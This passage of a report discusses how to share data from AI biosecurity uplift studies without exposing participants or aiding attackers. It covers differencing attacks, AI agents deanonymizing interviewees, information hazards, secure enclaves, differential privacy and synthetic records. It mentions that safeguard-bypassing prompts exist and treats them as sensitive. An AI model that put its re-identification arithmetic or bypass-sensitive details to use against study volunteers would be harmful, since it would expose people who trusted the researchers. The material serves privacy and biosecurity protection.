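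Released data can reveal whether a participant succeeded even when many people share the same characteristics. In the invented table, 5 of the 6 experienced daily users with AI succeeded. Someone who knows that a colleague belongs to that group can be fairly confident that the colleague succeeded, without knowing which record is theirs. If all six had succeeded, they would be certain, and the same would be true of a group of 60. A stricter standard called l-diversity requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive fact. The EMA says l-diversity may not be suitable for clinical reports because it limits what readers can infer from the data. The same problem applies to uplift studies, because analysts need to see when nearly everyone in a group succeeds.

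### How two safe tables can expose one person

Differencing means subtracting one published table from another. Suppose the invented study's researchers publish one paper with results for everyone and a second that leaves out people who quit early. Both papers report results for daily AI users in the AI arm who have under a year of laboratory experience.

| | People | Successes | Average reasoning score |
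|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, everyone | 12 | 6 | 112 |
| Second paper, without early leavers | 11 | 6 | 113 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 101 |

Both groups meet the minimum size of 11, but a reader can combine the papers to learn that one person quit early, failed the task and scored 101 on the reasoning test. Subtracting the smaller group's total score from the larger group's gives the person's score (12 × 112 − 11 × 113 = 101). If the researchers had rounded the averages to whole numbers, the true score could be up to about 12 points higher or lower, but the reader would still know that the person quit and failed.

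The researchers therefore have to check each new table against everything they have already published. Active Site would need to compare any new cross-tabulation with both of its published sets of baseline tables. Extra breakdowns requested by outsiders create the same problem, because a breakdown that is harmless alone may identify participants when someone combines it with another.

### What language models have changed

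Matching records to people used to take expertise and many hours. Several 2026 studies show that AI agents (language models that can search the web or run code by themselves) now do much of this work cheaply.

In the best-known case, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work in December 2025, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the scientists interviewed had discussed published work, and that an AI agent linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A publication with several authors only narrows down who was interviewed, but some of the matches were theses with a single author.

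Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists from the same collection and judged that it had correctly named nine. They also tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real names they knew, after removing direct identifiers from the users' profiles. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These people had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than users who try to stay anonymous.

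In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people. The five best set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the people correctly. When the researchers removed the names of people, places and organisations from a sample of transcripts that models had identified, 85% were still identified by at least one model. Among all 1,250 real interviews, however, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure excludes any correct matches they couldn't confirm, but the large gap suggests that people with detailed public web pages, on whom the synthetic interviews were based, are much more exposed than the average volunteer.

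All of this evidence is about free text, so it applies most directly to chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Over eight weeks, a volunteer might mention a course, a job or a home town to a chatbot. Search logs carry similar risks. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 40 search histories with distinctive details from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and an agent identified 10 of the people behind them. Volunteers who use study computers only for study tasks would leave fewer clues, but researchers should not publish free text or search logs without restrictions.

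Ko and colleagues also tested structured data, which is closer to what an analyst needs for reweighting. They gave agents 1,000 nameless histories of film ratings and two ratings from one person, with the dates off by up to three weeks and some scores off by a star. GPT-5 picked the right history 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an algorithm designed for the task. With four ratings, both models were right about 95% of the time or more.

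A dated record of each attempt at each task resembles those histories. A volunteer who remembers roughly when a colleague passed two tasks might find the colleague's row. Five tasks provide fewer distinguishing details than thousands of films, but there are far fewer rows to search.

If 11 rows match on every trait an outsider could learn, no model can tell them apart. But AI agents let outsiders learn more, because they can quickly collect a suspected participant's degrees, laboratory jobs and posts about a summer study. When researchers count how many participants share the same traits, they should include any trait that a web search could reveal.

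### What identification could cost a participant

Someone who finds a volunteer's record may learn that the volunteer succeeded at a task chosen because it resembles part of an attack. Active Site's volunteers produced a harmless virus, but an employer or official running a background check might notice only that they had made a virus with an AI's help. Someone planning an attack could also use the results to find capable people to recruit or coerce, which is less likely but worse.

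Participants can also be embarrassed by failing a task, and their records may include reasoning scores or answers about perfectionism. In Yu and colleagues' study, 17 of the 40 participants attacked machines they did not have permission to test, which someone who works in computer security would have good reason to keep private.

Li lists further harms to the people in Anthropic's interviews, including distress, damage to working relationships and exposure of possible breaches of an employer's rules. The risk can also grow after release as more information about participants appears online and models improve, and researchers can't recall copies that others have already made.

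### What participants agreed to

Consent forms determine much of what researchers can share later, and vague wording can lead to disputes, as it did with the Anthropic interviews. The interviewer told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li argues that they could reasonably have expected anonymity. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

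Uplift researchers can avoid this by stating in the consent form who may receive which data. The wording "only the study team will see your answers" rules out giving individual records to outside analysts, even under strict conditions. The wording "we may share coded records with approved researchers, who must agree not to identify you" permits controlled access but not public posting. If researchers intend to publish a file, they should say so in the form and warn that someone might identify participants. Promising complete anonymity is unwise because nobody can guarantee it.

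If the original consent wording was too narrow, researchers can ask participants again for permission to share their data, as Li recommended to Anthropic. But the people who reply may differ from those who don't, which is a problem for reweighting. If volunteers who failed or dropped out were less likely to agree, the shared records would overstate success rates. The researchers would need to report how many people in each arm declined.

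Ethics boards add their own conditions. At Active Site, an outside board approved the protocol and every amendment, and volunteers gave written consent. Hong and colleagues write that the consent materials stressed voluntary participation and the right to keep pay for time already spent after withdrawing, but they don't say whether the materials covered data sharing. Releasing individual records would probably require another amendment if the protocol didn't cover it. A table with large groups is less likely to need one, since it resembles the summaries that trials already publish.

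### Data-protection law

European law distinguishes anonymous data from pseudonymised data. Data are anonymous, and exempt from data-protection law, if nobody can identify the people in them by any means reasonably likely to be used. In pseudonymised data, codes replace names, but whoever holds the key can still link the records to people. A cross-tabulation with large groups could count as anonymous, but a file with one row per volunteer is usually only pseudonymised, at least while the research team keeps the key.

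The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, clarified what happens when an organisation gives pseudonymised data to someone without the key. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the board hadn't told them it would do this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision. In September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside that court's judgment and sent the case back.

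In one respect, the ruling helps researchers who want to share data. The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. An analyst who receives coded records from an uplift study, without the key and with no realistic way to identify anyone, might therefore have fewer legal duties than the team that sent them.

Whether the released data count as personal data depends on what the recipient can find out. A file might be anonymous to a statistician abroad but personal data to someone who spent the summer in the same laboratory as the participants. As AI agents make identification easier, data that once fell outside the definition could come within it. The argument that the data are anonymous is weakest for public release, because anyone might download the file, including former volunteers.

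The court also held that an organisation's duty to inform people depends on whether it could identify them itself when it collected their data. A research team nearly always can, since it has to enrol and pay its volunteers. The team therefore has to tell them about later sharing even if the recipient could not identify them.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. The General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies and universities, defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. The ruling probably doesn't affect Active Site's trial, which took place in the United States with local volunteers. A research group in the EU that might share coded records should name the likely recipients, or at least what kinds they are, before it enrols its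 first volunteer.

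## Could the released data help an attacker?

Data that identify nobody could still do harm if they help someone plan an attack. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's categories bear on uplift studies:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
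- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already public. Attackers have a great many options, and learning which ones worry experts saves them much of the search.

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme involved more than one of these. American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group to start it, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, reports that al-Qaeda then copied methods from scientific journals and began growing anthrax bacteria, but never managed a large-scale release.

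Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might misuse it and what they already know. Publishing an easy fact gives little to a few sophisticated attackers, who could probably work it out themselves, but it could matter if there are many unsophisticated attackers, because a lot of them would never have found it. Information is most dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a plan.

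### Which parts of the data carry the risk

An uplift data set contains several kinds of information, and the most dangerous kinds are mostly ones that reweighting doesn't need.

| Part of the data | What an attacker could learn | Does reweighting need it? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' traits alone | What the volunteers were like | Yes | Very low |
| Success rates by profile | How often people like them succeed | Yes | Usually low |
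| Results by stage | Where people get stuck and where AI helps | For some targets | Depends on the task |
| Models and safeguards | Which models help, and how well their safeguards work | Only in general terms | Low for general labels, high for working bypasses |
| Chat logs and notebooks | Instructions, mistakes and corrections | No | High |

A list of participants' ages, degrees and laboratory experience contains nothing about how to do the task. It also includes none of the information that McCaslin and colleagues say could create a security risk, such as detailed guidance on acquiring weapons or completing critical parts of an attack, or little-known details about specific pathogens. At most, unusual eligibility rules might hint at the kind of attack the researchers had in mind.

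The risk from releasing results by stage is harder to judge. An attacker could learn from them where beginners usually fail, and therefore which step to get expert help with. For standard laboratory techniques, the results reveal little, because experienced biologists already know which steps are difficult. The risk would be greater for a task closer to making a real weapon. Active Site reduced the risk by choosing a harmless virus and by using unrelated biological materials in different tasks, so that the tasks didn't form one continuous procedure.

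Researchers can also hide what a stage involves, without changing the reweighted estimate, by labeling its column "stage C" instead of using the real name. But outsiders then can't judge for themselves how closely stage C resembles part of an attack.

Analysts need to know which AI models participants used and whether the safeguards were on, but they don't need the wording of a prompt that got past a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends naming the models publicly in most cases. It recommends sharing specific vulnerabilities only with people who need to act on them, at least until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

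Some safeguards may work only if attackers can't recognise them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, which are easy to spot and work around. If a developer adopted this tactic, releasing chat logs with the wrong answers marked would help attackers avoid them.

Chat logs and notebooks are the most dangerous part of the data and the hardest to anonymize. They may contain working instructions and show what errors people made and how they corrected them. The models in Active Site's trial ran without safety filters, so logs from a trial like that could include answers that ordinary users would struggle to get.

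Reweighting doesn't require any of this text. If an analyst needs a fact found only in the notebooks, such as whether each participant chose a workable method, the researchers can read the notebooks and add a yes-or-no column. Rodriguez and colleagues' count from Active Site's notebooks could supply such a column.

### Do results by profile encourage attacks?

Success rates by participant profile are the difficult case because outsiders need them, or an equivalent model, to reweight a study, but attackers could use them to learn which people gain most from AI. The rates could also convince someone that an attempt is worth making.

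In the invented study B, 40% of all participants with AI succeeded, but 80% of those with both biology training and AI skill did. Someone with both would learn that their chances were twice the headline rate, and someone organising a group would learn whom to recruit.

This effect is real, but it would probably make little difference to an attack. An organiser would prefer a trained biologist who is good with AI even without a study. With only 20 people in that group, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Succeeding at a test task is also much easier than carrying out an attack, so an attacker couldn't read their own chance of success from such a table. Hong and colleagues point out that their volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

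The results most likely to encourage an attacker are often public already. Besides its finding about safeguards, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The paper calls its findings a potential attention hazard. It defends publication on the grounds that hiding the evidence would make safeguards harder to develop, and says that it leaves out operational detail. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, also acknowledges that someone could misuse the findings. With those results already published, a table showing which novices did best would add little encouragement.

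News coverage can also create more risk than the technical publication behind it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how researchers published methods for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and journalists then explained the implications to a much larger audience. Journalists are unlikely to cover a table of success rates in an appendix unless someone turns it into a striking claim.

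The argument for withholding information is stronger when a result is both surprising and easy to act on. Suppose a study found that a two-hour course in using AI tripled novices' success rate on a dangerous task. Attackers could take such a course, whereas they couldn't quickly gain ten years of laboratory experience. The researchers could still publish success rates by level of AI skill while keeping the course materials private. If the finding itself was too dangerous to reveal, they could combine the results of people who took the course with those of people who didn't, though this would make the reweighted estimate less accurate.

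The Frontier Model Forum supports publishing participants' overall performance, which it considers unlikely to increase the risk, but recommends sharing detailed analysis and interpretation only within trusted networks. A breakdown by laboratory experience could fall into either category, so this advice does not settle whether results by profile should be public. The case for publishing such a breakdown is much stronger for tasks like those in the Active Site trial, because the security risk is small.

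### What secrecy costs

Withholding data also prevents people from finding mistakes. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They got permission to publish without releasing its genetic sequence, in case someone used the sequence to make the toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding it severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked.

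Policymakers who can't see an uplift study's results by profile can't catch a misleading average either, whether it understates the danger or exaggerates it.

Secrecy can also give information away. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Attackers could draw a similar conclusion from a missing table if developers published tables only when the results were reassuring. Suppose half of all studies find worrying uplift, and developers release full tables for 90% of the reassuring studies but only 10% of the worrying ones. A study without a full table would then have a 90% chance of being a worrying one.

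The Frontier Model Forum's advice could lead to this pattern. The Forum says developers may choose to keep most potentially harmful information private when a model crosses a danger threshold, and reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a capability. That openness is reasonable, because outsiders need evidence to check a claim of safety. But researchers could avoid sending a signal by choosing the format of their tables before they see any results, and changing it only to avoid a specific danger. A worrying result would still become public, but a developer reveals much of that anyway when it announces a higher risk level or adds stronger safeguards.

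### How researchers decide what to release

A ten-member advisory board, which included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, authorised Active Site's paper. The paper reports how many volunteers in each arm reached each step of the laboratory tasks. An attacker could learn more from these results than from a breakdown of final success by education or AI experience. If a board is willing to authorise the step-by-step results, it is hard to see a security reason to refuse the breakdown for the same tasks.

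Some developers have disclosed less. Paskov and colleagues report that published uplift results often omit important methods because of safety concerns, and cite Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models as an example. One of their interviewees complained that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or completed a planning exercise. Knowing a study's length would help attackers very little, so security is a weak reason to omit that detail. Commercial confidentiality may also prevent developers from publishing details, and readers can't tell which reason applies unless the developer explains.

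Another interviewee proposed advisory boards that include scientists, specialists in the relevant threat and, for bioterrorism studies, national security advisers. Paskov and colleagues combine this with tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. But a board's judgement is only as independent as its members. Active Site's board included representatives of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models. A developer that picked its own board would have a more serious conflict of interest. Publishing the board's reasons, as far as security allows, would help outsiders judge its decision.

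RAND's working paper offers a way to make these decisions more consistent. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores place the research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can proceed without restriction, while higher-risk work may go ahead with limits on publishing methods or data. Researchers assess the hazard before a project is approved, early in the work and at the end, and an independent review body oversees the process.

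RAND designed this system for research projects and their findings, but a board could use it to grade each part of an uplift data set separately. The board could then release a table of participants' experience while keeping the chat logs private. If it graded the whole set together, the table would face the same restrictions as the logs.

Researchers can redact the sensitive parts of a document and release the rest. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing an example question with dangerous details removed, such as the name of the virus. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that marks each gap and states roughly how many words are missing, so readers can still judge how complex the task is. For uplift studies, they recommend disclosing as much about the task's design as feasible without creating an information hazard.

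They also suggest that developers make redacted reports more credible by giving the missing details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from it in the report. For an uplift study, the statement could confirm that "stage C" is a reasonable stand-in for part of an attack and that the published table matches the participants' records. Outsiders could then reweight the results without seeing the sensitive material.

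### What happened when scientists tried partial release

A dispute over bird flu research shows how hard it can be to arrange restricted access at the last minute. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 was often deadly in people but did not spread easily among them. Another team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had got a similar result by a different method, and both teams had submitted papers to journals.

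In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The US government planned a system to give the full versions to approved readers with a legitimate need, such as public health researchers.

That system was never ready. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, partly because national laws differ, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its position. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* and *Science* published the full papers in May and June.

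Partial release was especially hard in this case because the same details were both dangerous and useful. Lewis and colleagues explain that critics feared the genetic sequences would help someone make a damaging virus, while supporters wanted health agencies to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and other animals. Uplift data are easier to divide, because an analyst who wants to reweight a study needs to know which participants succeeded but doesn't need the instructions they followed.

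Timing is a problem for both. By the time the American board gave its advice, Fouchier had presented the work and the papers were with the journals. Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before research begins, because a late attempt to keep information secret can draw attention to it. Before recruiting anyone, uplift researchers can choose reviewers, agree on what each kind of reader may see, and write the consent forms to match. They may have to find those reviewers themselves. RAND's working paper cites criticism that the American board has offered no technical help with difficult cases since the H5N1 dispute.

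## How could outsiders run the analysis without being given the data?

Outside analysts can get reweighted results from an uplift study in several ways without being given participants' records. An approved analyst can work on the records inside a secure computer system and take out only summaries. The organisation that holds the records can run the calculation itself for any target population the analyst submits. It can also publish a table of results with random noise added, or a file of invented participants who resemble the real ones.

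### Working on the records in a secure environment

Medical researchers have shared trial data through secure environments for more than a decade. For example, the Vivli repository holds trial data from dozens of companies and institutions, and the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project mainly handles requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials.

At Vivli, staff check that a request is complete and that the research team includes a qualified statistician. The organisation that contributed the data then checks whether it can supply the requested data, and an independent panel judges the proposal, although not every study goes through all three steps. The team must also complete training and sign a non-negotiable data use agreement.

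Outsiders usually run the analysis in a remote workspace. Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process* (2026) allows analysts to export averages, standard deviations, counts, graphs and their own code, but individual records must stay inside. Staff take five to seven business days to check each export. Researchers must also submit any paper for review 30 days before they send it to a journal. The organisations that contributed the data can comment on the science, but the researchers don't have to follow their advice.

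YODA limits the company's influence further. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) explains that the project makes the final decision on every request. Neither its reviewers nor the company can see who made the request or who funds the requester, and the company checks only practical matters, such as whether the trial recorded the necessary variables. An uplift repository would benefit from the same rule, because a developer might otherwise favour analysts it expects to be friendly.

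Many secure environments follow a set of rules called the Five Safes. Lifebit, a company that sells such environments, lists the question each rule addresses. The last column of the table shows how they apply to uplift studies.

| Rule | Question | In an uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Are the analysts qualified and trustworthy? | Statistical skill, no ties to a rival developer |
| Safe projects | Is the proposal sound and in the public interest? | A stated target population and a reason for it |
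| Safe settings | Is the workspace secure? | No downloads of individual records |
| Safe data | Has someone removed identifying details? | Covariates, arm and outcomes, but no chat logs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Minimum group sizes, checked against earlier tables |

Checking results before release needs the most care because uplift studies are small. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, makes analysts describe how they have protected people in each set of results, according to its *Requesting release of research outputs*. Analysts can't share a result until staff approve it, and OpenSAFELY's *Requesting file release* forbids them even to mention it aloud or let someone look over their shoulder.

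### How often requests succeed, and how long they take

By 1 October 2026, Vivli (2026) had received 2,233 data requests. It had approved 1,054 and denied 281, while researchers had withdrawn 865. Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reports that some requests were denied because they fell outside a contributor's sharing policy or asked for data that the trials had never collected. Publishing a list of an uplift study's covariates would prevent requests for data it never collected.

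YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data by August 2018. It had approved 90 and rejected none, but had sent 36 back for revision. By January 2025 it had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025).

These figures suggest that delay and effort stop more projects than refusals do. *Opening clinical trial data* described the process at another large repository in 2015 as time-consuming and demotivating. *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*, a paper whose trial data are on Vivli, reports an average of two to three months for approval alone. For *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues requested the records of 62 trials behind European drug approvals and obtained them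 for only 10, after a median of 253 days. Legal review on their own side caused some of that delay.

An eight-month wait would be a serious problem for an uplift study, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Vivli's contributors often anonymise and upload a trial's data only after approving a request. Uplift researchers could avoid much of the wait by depositing a small, clean file on the day they publish their paper.

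The work of using a secure environment is harder to avoid. Of the 82 YODA projects that had received data by 2018, 19 had stopped because the investigators were too busy or lacked the statistical skill to use the platform. A secure environment is worth the work for an analyst who wants to redefine "trained", examine dropouts or search for new effect modifiers. An analyst who only wants to try a different target population needs a simpler method.

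### Asking the data holder to run the calculation

In remote calculation, the analyst submits each profile's share of the target population. The data holder applies the reweighting formula and returns the uplift and its standard error. The holder should also return the effective sample size and list any target profiles that have no participants. The exchange could take seconds if the holder automates it.

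Decision-makers in medicine already rely on calculations they can't fully repeat. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues note that even a national health agency often lacks the records of one of the trials in a comparison.

But answers to enough questions can reveal the table behind them. Each answer is a weighted sum of the uplifts in the cells, and the analyst chooses the weights. In study B of the earlier four-cell example, an analyst could submit these four targets:

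| Neither | AI skill only | Training only | Both | Answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 28 |

The weights in each column add to 100%, so the four answers add to the sum of the four uplifts, which is 80. Each answer is 20% of that sum plus 20% of one cell's uplift. To find a cell's uplift, the analyst multiplies the matching answer by 5 and subtracts 80, which gives 20, 0, 0 and 60. These are the exact uplifts in study B, although none of the targets looked suspicious.

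The same method works for any number of cells, as long as the analyst has as many answers as cells and no answer could be worked out from the others. If the researchers have published the study's average and the size of each cell, the analyst already has one answer and needs only three more in this example. The squares of the standard errors are also weighted sums, so the analyst can work out the standard error in each cell too. Together with the uplifts and the published totals, these standard errors are enough to recover every success count in study B.

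If the cells are large enough to publish, this does no harm. In a study with only one person per arm in some cells, it would reveal those people's results. The data holder could limit the number of questions, but the limit would have to cover all analysts together, since they could combine their answers. Rounding the answers helps only slightly, because an analyst can submit many similar targets and average out the rounding errors.

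A minimum group size is more reliable. The holder merges small cells before answering any queries, so anyone can recover at most a table that the holder would have been willing to publish. This protects participants well, but it removes much of the reason for remote calculation, since the holder could publish the merged table instead. Remote calculation is more useful when analysts want something a table can't provide, such as weights based on exact months of laboratory experience or a different rule for dropouts.

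DataSHIELD, free software that medical researchers use to analyse records held at several institutions, shows that such a system can work. Analysts type commands in the statistical language R, and each institution's server runs only functions its administrators have approved and returns summaries. By default, the servers block tables in which any cell contains only one or two people, and they reject regression models with too many coefficients for the number of participants.

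DataSHIELD can also fit one model to several studies without moving any records. Each study's server calculates totals that show how the coefficients should change to fit its own participants better, and sends back only those totals. The analyst's computer adds them up, updates the coefficients and repeats until the coefficients settle. The result is the same as fitting the model to the pooled records. Uplift researchers could use this to look for effect modifiers across several trials.

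An outsider who relies on remote calculation has to trust the holder to use the right data, but can run some checks. A target that matches the study's own mix of participants should return the published average, and a half-and-half blend of two targets should return the midpoint of their results. A holder that had altered the records consistently would pass both checks, so someone independent still has to compare the file with the original data.

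### Adding noise to a published table

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It requires the data holder to add randomness, and the definition compares what could happen with and without a given participant:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

D is a data set, and D′ is the same data set with one person added or removed. M is the random procedure that produces the release, and S is any set of possible releases. The formula means that adding or removing one person can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy.

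At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague took part could be at most 73% sure after seeing the release. The limit is weaker for someone who already knows that the colleague took part and wants to know whether the colleague succeeded. Changing a success to a failure alters two counts, so that person could go from 50% to at most 88% sure.

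The usual way to protect a table of counts is to add a random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If each participant appears in only one count, this noise must have a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1.

Study A has four profiles, two arms and two outcomes, which makes 16 counts. With 20 people of each profile in each arm, the noise introduces an error of about 6 points in the reweighted uplift of 32 points. The sampling error is already about 10 points, and the two errors are independent, so the total is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. This is a modest increase in error in return for a guarantee that holds however much a reader knows about the participants, including anything an AI agent can find online.

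Noise is a much bigger problem for more detailed tables. With the four three-level covariates considered earlier, Active Site's volunteers would be spread over 324 counts, averaging fewer than 0.5 people each. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 people would obscure counts that small. Lowering ε to 0.1 would raise the standard deviation to about 14 people, making even study A's table nearly useless.

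The noise shrinks faster than sampling error as samples grow. Doubling the number of people in each cell halves the effect of the noise, while sampling error falls by only about 30%. If researchers pooled four studies like study A, the noise would add about 1.4 points to a sampling error of about 5.

Publishing one noisy table is usually better than adding noise to answers one at a time. Anything analysts later calculate from the table has the same privacy guarantee, so they can try as many targets as they like. Separate answers each use up some of the privacy limit. To give four answers with a total ε of 1, the data holder would have to set ε at 0.25 for each and add four times as much noise to each as it would to a single answer.

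### Publishing invented participants

Synthetic records look like a normal data file, but each row describes someone who doesn't exist. A common way to make them is to generate one column at a time:

1. Fit a model to the real records for each column, using the columns before it as predictors.
2. Draw a value for the first covariate, such as biology training, from its distribution in the study.
3. Use the models to draw each further covariate, such as AI skill given training.
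4. Assign the invented person to an arm, and draw success or failure from the model for the outcome.
5. Repeat until the file has enough rows.

A synthetic file can preserve only the patterns included in the models used to generate it. If study B's outcome model omitted the interaction between training and AI skill, an analyst who reweighted the synthetic file would estimate an uplift of about 32 points instead of 44, as would an analyst using a published model with the same omission. The file's baseline table and average uplift would still look realistic, so the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the file.

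A more flexible model could preserve the interaction, but in small cells it might also reproduce real participants' data. If the only experienced virologist in the AI arm succeeded, a model that fits every cell exactly will make every synthetic experienced virologist in that arm succeed too. Synthetic data therefore don't avoid the conflict between privacy and detail.

Tests on trial data show that analyses of synthetic records can give the right direction for a result but the wrong size. In *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?*, Azizi, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made a synthetic version of the records of 1,543 colon cancer patients and repeated a published analysis. Patients with a bowel obstruction died at 1.56 times the rate of other patients in the real data, and 2.03 times in the synthetic data. All the patients came from a trial's control arm, so the test couldn't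 show whether synthetic records preserve a treatment's effect or how that effect varies between people.

Synthetic files can also make analysts overconfident. If researchers generated 16,000 rows from study A's 160 participants, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 1 point. The true uncertainty would still be at least 10 points, since the extra rows contain no new information.

Synthetic records are more useful for preparing an analysis than for carrying it out. An outsider can write and test code on them, then ask the data holder to run it on the real records. OpenSAFELY works similarly. Researchers develop their code on dummy data, and the platform runs it on patients' records.

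### When the target population is secret too

Governments may have information about likely attackers that they can't share with a developer. An intelligence agency might believe that a group has three trained biologists and is recruiting people who are good with AI. If the agency sent that profile to the developer to run the calculation, it would reveal what it knows.

The simplest solution is for the developer to give the government a cross-tabulation, which the government can reweight on its own computers. If the developer won't release the table, both sides could use a secure environment that neither controls. Existing repositories keep some of an analyst's work private from the company that supplied the data. For example, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com states in *Help Access to Data* that sponsors don't enter a research team's workspace unless the team asks for support.

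Another option is to use encryption. Some schemes let a computer add encrypted numbers together, and multiply them by ordinary ones, without decrypting them. Reweighting needs only those two operations. The government would encrypt each profile's share of the target population and send the encrypted shares to the developer. The developer would multiply each share by that profile's uplift, add the results and return the encrypted total, which only the government could read. This would hide the population data from the developer and the uplift for each profile from the government.

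However, a developer that can't see the target wouldn't know to reject one that contains only a single participant's profile. It would have to merge small cells beforehand and limit how many questions outsiders can ask. This is probably not worth the trouble when a trusted host could do the same calculation with ordinary software.

The government also has to be careful about what it publishes afterwards. If it announced an uplift of 44 points in study B, the developer could use its own table to work out that people with both training and AI skill make up between 60% and 73% of the target population. Announcing only that uplift was above 20 points would reveal much less.

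### Who could hold the data?

Government testing institutes are the natural hosts for analyses that use secret target populations and for studies of dangerous tasks, because they can employ staff with security clearance. They already have to decide what to withhold. UK AISI describes an article in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency, except for sensitive details such as data sets on chemical and biological hazards. But institutes often depend on developers' goodwill to test new models, which could make them reluctant to publish results that embarrass those developers.

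Independent evaluators know the tasks well and can judge whether a covariate makes sense. But the field is small, so they often have a stake in the studies. SecureBio, for example, helped run one of the main novice studies and analysed the notebooks from Active Site's novice study. It would be well qualified to hold other groups' data, but someone else should decide who can check the data from its own studies.

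Universities have statisticians, ethics boards and experience with confidential records, but they are less suited to handling classified information. YODA shows that a university can act as an intermediary between a company and its critics. Funding can also be a problem. Ross and colleagues report that companies had paid the whole cost of YODA, although the project kept control over decisions. For uplift data, charities or public funders would be a better source. Paskov and colleagues argue that such funders are well placed to support work that no single organisation has a reason to pay for.

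A university or an existing repository could host the data from a trial like Active Site's, in which the tasks were harmless and the researchers had already published step-by-step results. A testing institute should probably host data from studies with more dangerous tasks. In both cases, the host should be able to release results without the developer's permission.

### Terms of access

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers some of these points. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it applies the standard to its own work:

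- It asks for the access it needs, and says so publicly if the access was insufficient.
- It discloses its funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
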